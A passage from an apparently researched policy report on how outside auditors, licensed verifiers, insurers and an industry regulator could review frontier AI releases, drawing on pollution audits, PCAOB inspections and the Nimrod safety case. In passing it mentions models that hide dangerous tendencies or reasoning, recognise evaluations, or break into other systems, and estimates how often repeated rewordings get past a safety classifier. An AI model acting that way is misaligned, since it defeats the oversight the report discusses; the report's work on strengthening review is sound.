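The leniency also persisted despite a good deal of supervision. In 2010 the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of testing facilities, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. This may well have prevented worse leniency, but it did not remove the incentive to please customers. AI reviewers would probably face the same pressure if a state licensed them and let developers choose among them. More reviewers are needed, but the pressure might be strongest on new ones, because a firm without clients has the most to gain from a reputation for being easy to work with.

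Competition can also discourage misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a study of companies in general, which found that those under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved did worse in the market afterwards, but the effect was significant only when they faced competition.

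The two findings are compatible because the misconduct harms different people in each case. A customer who dislikes how a company behaves can go to a competitor. The owner of a polluting car benefits when the inspector cheats, while other people breathe the fumes. A developer that hires its own reviewer is in the same position as the car owner. If someone who would bear the losses from a dangerous model, such as an insurer, chose the reviewer instead, competition among reviewers might make them stricter.

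### Inspecting the reviewers

Another approach leaves the company free to choose and pay its auditor but has a public authority inspect the auditor's work. The United States adopted this approach for company accounts in 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board must inspect an audit firm every year if the firm has at least 100 clients that issue securities in the US, and at least once every three years if it has fewer. It must publish a report on each inspection.

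The effect of the inspections is hard to measure inside the United States because they cover every auditor of companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and began alongside other reforms. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) therefore studies foreign companies registered with the commission. Some governments do not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, so the paper compares auditors who could face an inspection with those who could not.

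Auditors open to inspection did better on several measures of quality. For example, they were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The two groups did not differ before the inspections began, so the inspected countries probably did not simply start with better auditors. But the countries were not a random sample, and a government that admitted US inspectors might also have tightened its own rules at the time.

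One of these measures, the auditor's warning about a client's survival, may be misleading. *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* used the PCAOB's records of faults in individual audits and found that audits with this warning tended to have more faults than audits without it. Aobdia interprets this as a "disclaimer effect", meaning that auditors may use the warning to protect themselves. AI reviewers who expected an inspection might likewise add caveats to every conclusion without testing the model any better. An inspector would have to examine their working files, since counting caveats would reward this habit.

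Inspections may also improve auditors' methods. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, looked at companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the US but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. Auditors did better work for these companies after their first PCAOB inspection, and the improvement was larger than the threat of inspection alone could explain. Inspecting AI reviewers could have a similar benefit, especially while the field has no agreed methods.

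The inspector can also come under pressure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives reasons to suspect that the PCAOB is being pushed to go easy on the largest audit firms. This is one commentator's concern, not an established fact, but any inspector of a concentrated market has a similar difficulty. If only two organisations could review a frontier model properly, finding one of them unfit would leave developers with a single reviewer.

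### The Nimrod safety case

Pollution readings and bond ratings are much simpler than the documents behind an AI release. A closer comparison is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto hot pipes, and the fire broke out where the crew could not reach it and no automatic system could put it out (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

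The defence company BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had already written a safety case for the aircraft, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and ended in March 2005, eighteen months before the fire. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the loss. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

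The review blamed all three organisations. BAE Systems had misled the project team and QinetiQ about hazards it had left unresolved, according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. According to a press report preserved in News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, QinetiQ had not properly checked BAE's conclusions, and the ministry's team had approved the work when it was plainly wrong to do so.

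Rules about who pays or chooses the adviser might not have prevented this. An adviser with no conflict of interest is of little use if it accepts the author's account of which problems remain. The ministry's team did not stand to profit from the approval, but it had a conflict of its own because it had helped to write the document it approved. This suggests that public bodies also need to separate the people who prepare a safety case from those who judge it.

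AI reviewers who work mainly from a developer's information could make QinetiQ's mistake. They could guard against it by drawing a random sample of the hazards that the developer marks as resolved and tracing each one back to the test records. Suppose a document lists 100 resolved hazards, but 20 of them are still open. A reviewer who checks ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only two are still open, the chance is 19%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting careless work, but it is likely to miss a single concealed danger and cannot find a hazard that nobody listed.

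Haddon-Cave's own position was not obviously independent. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, notes that his review had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. The article nevertheless judges the review independent because its conclusions were so severe. Haddon-Cave's task was easier than QinetiQ's in one respect, since he was investigating an aircraft that had already crashed, while QinetiQ had to question the safety of one that was still flying.

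The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority, as Haddon-Cave noted in a statement that December. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary of the review by the consultancy Risktec, adds that safety documents should be succinct, proportionate and easy to understand. AI system cards can fall far short of this standard, and the length of the Claude Mythos Preview system card makes it harder for a reviewer to notice what is missing.

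### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reform worked partly because engineers could easily repeat the auditors' measurements, testing for the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later. Some claims in release documentation could be checked the same way, such as a model's score on a hacking test or the share of dangerous requests that a classifier blocks. A second team could repeat these measurements with the same model and settings, and an authority could pay reviewers according to how closely their results matched the second team's.

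The most important judgements are harder to check, because no instrument can measure the chance that a model is hiding a dangerous tendency. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, a back-check would have added a third opinion. If an authority paid reviewers for agreeing with the back-check, it would reward them for guessing what the second team was likely to say, even when they had good reasons to disagree.

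AI reviewers may also be biased in a different way from the auditors in Gujarat, many of whom seem to have invented figures. Nothing comparable has come to light about the groups that review frontier models, which are more likely to be sincere but too favourable to a developer they know well. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Assigning and paying reviewers independently of the developer could still reduce this bias, but the threat of a back-check would do less, because people who believe their own conclusions do not expect to be caught out.

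Frontier AI also differs in having only a few developers and capable reviewers, whereas the Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year. If an authority assigned three reviewers at random, each developer would soon meet the same ones again, and the reviewers would still need the developer's cooperation. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when auditors need time to learn a client's business, as AI reviewers probably do.

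Random back-checks are also less likely to reach a reviewer who completes few reviews. If every audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor with 15 clients has a 96% chance of at least one back-check in a year. For an AI reviewer who completes four reviews a year, the chance is only 59%. But an authority with so few reviews to oversee could back-check every one, provided it could find a second qualified team.

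A concentrated market might also make reviewers more careful about their reputations. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument in principle, but add that recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets do not keep reporting reliable without oversight.

Finally, catastrophic errors are too rare to show which reviewers are good, whereas researchers can check bond ratings against years of defaults. Suppose that developers release 20 frontier models a year and that, with strict reviewers, each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 82%. If lenient reviewers doubled the risk of each release, it would still be 67%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the reviewers had been strict.

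Reviewers could instead build a record on smaller failures, such as safeguards that users defeat within weeks of launch or dangerous abilities that later testers discover. If an authority recorded each reviewer's predictions before release and compared them with what happened, it could learn within a few years who was usually too optimistic. It would still have to assume that reviewers who predict small failures well also judge large ones well, and there is no evidence yet on whether they do.

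## Can private auditors hired by developers do the job?

Most current American plans for outside review rely on private reviewers, whom the developer would usually choose and pay. The White House has endorsed external auditors in a voluntary accord, Illinois will require them from 2028, and several bills would have the state license them. The plans differ in how much the public learns from a review and in what happens after an unfavorable one.

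### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

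- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattack and biological and chemical threats. They must also keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
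- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside reviewer.

The third layer covers only whether a safeguard is operating as intended. Suppose a developer designs a classifier to block 95% of requests for help with a weapon. An auditor tests it, finds that it does, and correctly reports that it is operating as intended. But an attacker who tries 20 independent wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. The auditor can address whether 95% is good enough, and whether the company should release the model at all, only if the company asks.

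The company hires the auditor and presumably pays it. Companies listed on US exchanges have a better arrangement for auditing their accounts, because a committee of independent directors must appoint the auditor and set its fee. An AI developer's board committee could do the same under the accord. The auditor would then depend less on the executives whose launch it was examining, though the directors would still share the company's interest in the result.

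In the passages that news reports quote, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, with no mention of publishing them. The company is supposed to fix the problem after a bad finding, but nothing in those passages requires it to delay a release in the meantime. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". But under the four layers, each company reports to its own board, so a rival would have no audit findings to act on.

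Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. The accord could therefore matter most at the companies that have had the least outside review. Unlike the other four signatories, SpaceX and Nvidia did not take part in METR's pilot assessment of AI agents in early 2026. A public promise can also have some legal force, because a company that falsely told customers or investors it had an independent auditor might be liable for deceiving them.

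Outside experts disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

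### Auditors by the end of the year

The accord originally set no dates. On 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company should have done | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
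| Engaged an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announced its plan and schedule for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopted minimum standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Had independent directors meet to check whether it is keeping to the accord (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

This order creates two difficulties. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will apply. The auditor could use that month to criticise a draft of the standards, but it might then have helped to write the rules it later applies. The board committee may also first meet after executives have chosen the auditor, so the directors would be left with an auditor they did not choose.

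The pledges remain voluntary, and no date has been set for finishing an audit. By the end of January, a company could have met every deadline without an outsider testing anything. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. The government would therefore hear about the audits through an organisation that developers fund. Faisal adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover.

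*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the meeting published in the Jerusalem Post, names no auditors. OpenAI had already presented its November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and a fourth assessor as fulfilling the accord, and Anthropic was working with METR and Accenture. If the other four companies hire the same few evaluators, each evaluator may have to assign fewer staff to each review or turn work away. The companies could also hire the large audit and consulting firms, which have more people but less experience of testing frontier models.

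### Who counts as an independent auditor?

A developer can satisfy the accord with a weak audit because the accord does not define who is qualified to conduct one, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) makes this criticism in *Schellman CEO* and notes that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Suppose a careful audit costs $2 million and a shallow one $500,000. Choosing the shallow one saves a developer $1.5 million and makes it less likely to hear bad news. The careful auditor then has to cut its price, and probably its work, to compete. In Gujarat before the reform, factories likewise paid less on average for a pollution audit than a proper one cost.

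Desai describes how an auditor might lose its objectivity without taking a bribe. It might help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or accept such a narrow scope that customers mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of their work. She also argues that the job needs the expertise of both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, and professional auditors, who know how to examine a company's governance and evidence.

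Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar case and calls for rules under the accord. It argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, who could otherwise be undercut by competitors. The accounting firm EY published Smith, Link and colleagues' *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026) for company directors. Schellman, EY and the auditor who wrote the Federal News Network article all work in a trade that would gain from more demand for audits.

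The criticism may still be right despite their interest, and the Gujarat evidence supports the worry about undercutting. But while some of the proposed rules would cost audit firms money, others would mainly keep out competitors. Independent quality checks would expose Schellman's own mistakes. Requiring accreditation would favour firms that already have it over a small research group that may know more about dangerous models. Desai's list also lets the developer choose its auditor and set the fee, and disclosure alone would do little to change the resulting incentives.

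Accountants and AI testers are starting to combine their methods. Desai reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, have announced a joint offering. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, which companies commonly use to show how they protect customers' data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly testing would suit the pace of AI releases better than an annual audit. Finding out whether a model recognises evaluations or hides its reasoning would still require different and probably deeper tests.

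### Annual audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to make outside audits compulsory for large frontier developers. The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires them to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit provisions start later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and the audits begin in 2028.

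The selection problem remains because the developer hires the auditor, so much depends on how strictly Illinois applies the word "independent". The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text the Illinois General Assembly considered before the signing, defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by or shares a common controller with another person. If the state counted every non-affiliate as independent, a developer could not use its own subsidiary, but it could use a firm that earned 80% of its income from the developer or one whose staff owned the developer's shares. A meaningful test would also have to cover fees, shareholdings and recent employment.

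The audit may not judge whether a model is safe. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as requiring safety audits of frontier models, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* and Levi and colleagues describe compliance audits. A compliance auditor takes the developer's own safety framework as given.

Still, a finding of non-compliance should matter more in Illinois than under the accord, because it may reveal a breach of the law, which officials can pursue if they learn of it. The act also requires large developers to publish transparency reports, which give the public more to compare with the company's conduct. According to Morrison Foerster, the act protects employees who raise safety concerns and gives them confidential channels for doing so. An employee who knows that the company misled its auditor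 can therefore report it more safely, which raises the chance that someone exposes a false approval.

An annual audit will often come too late to affect a particular release, but a company that expects an auditor to read its records may keep better ones from the start.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents independent verification as the law's main improvement over rules that rely on developers' own documents. Bramwell (2026), however, argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". This is slightly too strong, since METR and a few others already do some of the work, but they have no common standard that an auditor could apply or a court could consult. Illinois left about a year and a half between the law's signing and the first audits to develop such a standard.

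### Audits as a condition for listing shares

A stock exchange could require audits without waiting for a legislature. On 1 December 2026 the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a US exchange whose rules are meant to encourage companies to plan for the long term, announced that it had filed proposed AI safety standards with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The standards would require companies to have their AI risk policies and safeguards independently examined each year and to report publicly on them, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

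Public reporting would be an advantage over the accord, because investors could compare companies and people who do not own shares could read the reports too. If the examination worked like a financial audit, each company would choose and pay its own examiner, so the conflict of interest would remain. But an exchange can normally discipline a company that breaks its listing rules, and can eventually remove its shares from trading.

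The threat of delisting has limits. A developer that disliked the standards could list on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq instead. The Long-Term Stock Exchange also needs companies to list, so it has a reason not to make its rules too unpleasant. The threat would not apply to a developer with no publicly traded shares. Delisting a developer would also hurt its shareholders without withdrawing a dangerous model from use.

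The proposal would have more effect if the larger exchanges adopted the same standards, or if the SEC imposed them on every listed AI developer. Even then, the reports would serve investors first, so an examiner might spend more time on lawsuits and lost sales than on harm to people with no connection to the company.

### Licensed reviewers and regulatory markets

Under the accord nobody checks the auditors. Gillian Hadfield, who has also argued for licensed verifiers with Andrew Freedman, proposes what she calls regulatory markets, in which the government supervises private regulators instead of regulating developers directly. The idea works in five steps:

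1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate at which attackers can defeat a model's safeguards.
2. It licenses private organisations that appear able to achieve those outcomes.
3. Developers must buy oversight from one of these organisations.
4. The private regulator works out the detailed rules and tests, and checks the developers that have hired it.
5. The government monitors the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator that fails.

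For example, the government might require that no more than one in 1,000 serious attempts to obtain weapon instructions succeed. One licensed regulator might test this with human experts and another with automated attacks. If later testing showed that one in 50 attempts succeeded against models the second regulator had approved, the government would know to investigate that regulator.

Supporters of this arrangement argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They argue that competing private regulators could develop better tests and change them quickly. AI Frontiers traces a related version to the policy writer Dean Ball, who compares "private governance" with bank supervision. Fathom, the organisation Freedman heads, turned Ball's version into model legislation. The private reviewers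 in these schemes are called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

The bills that use private verifiers give certification quite different consequences:

| Measure | Status | Role of the private body | Legal effect for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Licensed IVOs audit risk management and report to federal overseers | The largest developers must hire one |
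| SB 813, California | Failed in the 2026 session | A body accredited by the attorney general sets standards | A developer that met them would gain a shield from tort liability |
| Connecticut's AI law | Enacted in spring 2026 | A multiyear pilot with up to five approved IVOs | Certification helps in court but is not a complete shield |

Virginia has also told a state commission to study the model. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. The bill would give federal overseers information that the accord leaves with the company's board. This is an important gain because an official could see an unfavourable audit even if the public could not.

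The California bill would have rewarded certification much more, with a full shield from tort liability, which is a company's duty to pay people it has wrongfully harmed. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm for which a court would hold the developer liable. The shield is then worth an expected $20 million to the developer, so it could pay an IVO generously and still save money. If the IVO wrongly passed the model, the victims would lose their claim against the developer. Connecticut's approach is safer because a court can still hear evidence that a certified company behaved carelessly.

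### Competition and the threat of losing a licence

Competition among IVOs could lower standards. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to pick the IVO likely to raise the fewest objections, and New York's car owners seem to have favored lenient garages in much the same way.

Defenders can reply that the state may withdraw an IVO's licence. This threat is strong in principle, because an IVO without a licence loses all its clients, not just one. Whether it works depends on how often the state discovers a false approval and how often it then acts. If a false approval brings an IVO $2 million in future work from one client, and its licence is worth $50 million, the false approval is profitable on average unless the chance of losing the licence is at least 4%.

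Suppose the state discovers one false approval in five but withdraws the licence in only a tenth of those cases. The chance of losing the licence is then 2%, which is too low to deter false approvals. If the state withdraws the licence in half of those cases, the chance rises to 10%, which is enough. But a state with only two or three qualified IVOs may hesitate to close one, particularly when developers are waiting for certificates. New York was willing to revoke 66 garage licences in a year partly because thousands of other garages remained. Fines or a temporary ban on new clients would be easier to impose on an IVO that would be hard to replace.

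The state would also have to decide what happens to models certified by an IVO that later loses its licence. If their certificates lapsed immediately, developers would have a reason to hire careful IVOs, which would counteract the incentive to be lenient. But officials might then hesitate even longer to withdraw a licence, since businesses and users might depend on the certified models. Allowing a few months for another IVO to review the models before their certificates lapsed would reduce this hesitation.

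Even a state determined to punish bad independent verification organisations (IVOs) must first be able to identify them. Supporters of private regulation favour it because government agencies lack expertise, but an agency needs some of the same expertise to tell a good IVO from a bad one. The state can judge IVOs by their results on common failures. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so the state would have to examine the IVOs' methods instead, and would need to hire its own experts or pay for independent back-checks to do so.

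Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. The proposal responds to safety claims that, by its account, rely entirely on evaluations by developers or vendors they select. That account overlooks government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, but it describes private reviews well. A clearinghouse that also assigned the evaluators would resemble the Gujarat reform more closely than the IVO bills do. It would need reliable funding and the power to make unwilling companies admit evaluators.

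### Insurance as a form of review

An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a different solution, which is to require developers to hold liability insurance against harm their models might cause. To set the price, the insurer would need to examine the models or hire someone to do it. It could demand better safeguards, charge more for a risky model or refuse to cover it. If the law made cover a condition of release, a developer could not release a model that every insurer refused to cover.

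The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, as it would an IVO. But an insurer pays for its own mistakes, honest or not. It might hire METR or an audit firm to examine a developer, and the auditor would then work for a client that loses money if the auditor misses a danger.

Insurance seems best suited to accidents that are serious but affordable. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of enabling a cyberattack that leaves the developer liable for $500 million. The insurer's expected loss is $10 million, so it must charge that much plus its costs and profit. If a new safeguard costs $2 million and halves the risk, the expected loss falls by $5 million. The insurer can then cut the premium by more than the safeguard costs, so the developer saves money by becoming safer, and the government doesn't have to know which safeguard to require.

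Insurers need not publish their reports, however, and may regard their assessments as trade secrets. Developers may also prefer to keep them private. Outsiders would know that a company was insured but might not know the price, the exclusions or the reasons. Publishing the premium and the main conditions would give them useful information without revealing how to attack the model.

The insurer also pays only when the developer is legally liable. If a terrorist used a model along with textbooks and other software, victims might be unable to prove that the attack would have failed without the model. The insurer could then ignore a real danger without losing money. A law that shielded certified developers from liability would weaken the insurer's incentive in the same way, so lawmakers cannot simply add California's kind of shield to compulsory insurance and expect both to work.

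### Harms too large or too rare to insure

The largest accidents break the link between the premium and the harm. An insurer's expected loss on one policy is roughly

p × M

where p is the chance of the accident and M is the smaller of the damage and the policy limit. Take a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage and a policy limit of $10 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is only $100 million.

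Now suppose a safeguard costs $500 million and would halve the risk. It would save society $5 billion in expected damage, ten times its cost, but reduce the insurer's expected loss by only $50 million. A premium discount of that size would not persuade the developer to buy it. The developer would also want to protect its own assets, and an insurer that could go bankrupt over a $10 billion claim would probably charge well above the expected loss, but neither is likely to make up the difference.

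Rare catastrophes create a different problem, because insurers normally use past claims to set premiums. A careless insurer would probably go years without a large claim, just as a careful one would, and it could win business by charging less. Its managers might have collected their bonuses and left before the first large claim.

Insurers also rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time. Car crashes are largely independent, so an insurer with a million drivers can predict its claims fairly well. But a flaw in one popular AI model could affect thousands of businesses in a day, and several developers might share the flaw if they used similar training methods. An insurer that covered many developers would then face all the claims at once.

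Insurers often exclude risks they cannot estimate. A compulsory insurance scheme would have to forbid exclusions for catastrophic harm, or policies could leave out the accidents that most concern the public. But insurers might then leave the market, and models that were safe enough to release would have no cover. Large developers might ask to insure themselves through a subsidiary. The law would have to prevent this, because the company would again be judging its own model and would be insuring it with its own money.

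The United States addressed a similar problem in nuclear power by adding a second layer of insurance. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, all the operators must contribute, up to a limit. A comparable scheme for AI would raise the amount available to victims and give developers a financial reason to worry about one another's releases. Victims or taxpayers would still bear any damage above the pool's limit. The pool would also be much less diversified than one drawing on dozens of reactors, because only a handful of frontier developers would share the bill.

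## How would an industry body review releases?

An industry body would review every developer, so none could look for a lenient auditor, as developers can when they hire their own. But developers would help write the body's rules. Most American proposals for such a body copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms.

### How a self-regulatory organisation works

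FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under the supervision of a government agency. Firms must join and fund it, and the agency can approve, change or replace its rules. Congress has used the same model for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

A brokerage firm cannot trade securities in the US without belonging to FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the SEC. FINRA inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or bar them permanently. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

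FINRA's rules can change fairly quickly. A minor change takes effect when FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major one needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months.

In April 2026 Thomas described how a similar body might handle an AI release. If a new model scored above a set threshold in a test of biological risk, the developer would have to submit results from further tests before deploying it. If the results were inadequate, the body could demand better safeguards or block the release. If the developer went ahead anyway, the body could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the body did nothing, the supervising agency could sue to suspend the model.

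The Frontier Model Forum has none of these powers. Thomas calls it a "proto-SRO" because most leading developers already belong to it and use it to coordinate their work on risk. But membership is voluntary, and xAI had not joined when he wrote. No agency supervises the Forum.

### The proposals of 2026

The idea spread in the summer, while the government was intervening in releases case by case. Anthropic had temporarily disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of export controls, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered these measures excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation. Google's plan adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". FARO would also cover foreign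 models. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Submission would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deployment in the US once the process had proved effective. A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and industry would pay for the staff and computing power. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body working before the end of the year.

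Thirty days is about twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, but much shorter than the eleven weeks METR's staff spent at Anthropic for their November assessment. In that time, a reviewer could repeat important tests and question staff, but probably could not settle a dispute like the one over Anthropic's warning threshold for automated research.

Days after Hassabis's essay, news emerged of a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan, which would also let Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks help the AI companies set safety standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it in July, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was still unclear what tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

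By September the federal route had stalled because a draft executive order lacked enough support inside the administration. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight.

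Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan an industry body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Common standards would answer one complaint about the September 2026 accord, its failure to define a competent audit. But the developers would then decide together who is qualified to audit them.

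| | Thomas (July) | Hassabis | Plan linked to Bessent | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Independent majority, with elected industry seats | Independent technical experts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Funding | Levy on computing providers | Industry | Unclear in July | Unknown |
| Supervisor | An agency in the Commerce Department | Federal government | SEC | None |
| Time for review | No fixed period | Up to 30 days before release | Unclear in July | Unknown |
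| Power to stop a release | Yes, subject to appeal | Review voluntary at first, later a condition of US deployment | Unclear in July | Unknown |
| Latest reported position | Published proposal | Published proposal | Under White House review in July | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |

None of these plans has become law, and the September 2026 accord did not create a common reviewer. The Standards Authority is closest to operating, but it has no supervisor, and its membership is voluntary, so a developer that disliked its findings could leave.

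### Thomas's design

Thomas's July article is the most detailed of the proposals. It would require every American company with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations to join the industry body. That threshold is about the same as the one in California's law. The supervisor would update it and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas does not want the members to control the threshold, because it determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules.

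The board would approve rules and settle disputes over enforcement. Independent governors, who have no material business relationship with a member, would outnumber industry governors by two or three. In April Thomas proposed giving every member firm a seat. He now wants members to elect the industry governors, to keep the board small enough to work and make it harder for a single firm to push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals.

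An independent candidate would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors to join the board. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would let the industry governors reject anyone they expected to be strict. If they rejected every candidate, seats would stay empty as terms ended. Independent governors who outnumbered industry governors by two would lose that lead after two vacancies. Letting the supervisor fill any seat still empty after a deadline would prevent this, but it would give politicians more influence over the board.

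Technical staff would draft the rules and design the tests, with help from people on loan from member companies. Separate enforcement staff would run the tests and audit each developer's practices, from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. They would be kept apart so that a developer's own employees had no contact with the people judging its model. Models would have to pass review for their first release to the developer's own staff as well as for any public launch.

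If enforcement staff suspected a violation and the developer disagreed, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. The case would go to formal adjudication only if they failed. The developer could then appeal to the board, next to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. Thomas sets no deadlines for these steps, although a developer whose rival is launching in a few weeks might lose more from a slow appeal than from a ruling against it.

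The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate. At 0.1%, for example, $100 billion of spending on computing would raise $100 million. In April Thomas had proposed charging developers fees instead. The levy would spread the cost over many more companies, so one developer would have less power to threaten the budget. But Google both sells computing power and develops frontier models, so it would still help fund the body that reviews its releases.

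Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who would form a committee across the companies and could report new dangers directly to the board. The SRO could require a licence for those who sign off on evaluations. An officer who approved a false evaluation could then lose the right to do the same job at any member company, which would give officers a professional reason to refuse if their employer demanded a false signature.

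To supervise the SRO, Thomas would build a new agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The agency could ask the SRO for a rule on a particular subject by a set date, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas expects that without this threat the SRO would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop.

### Pay, expertise and the president's power to dismiss

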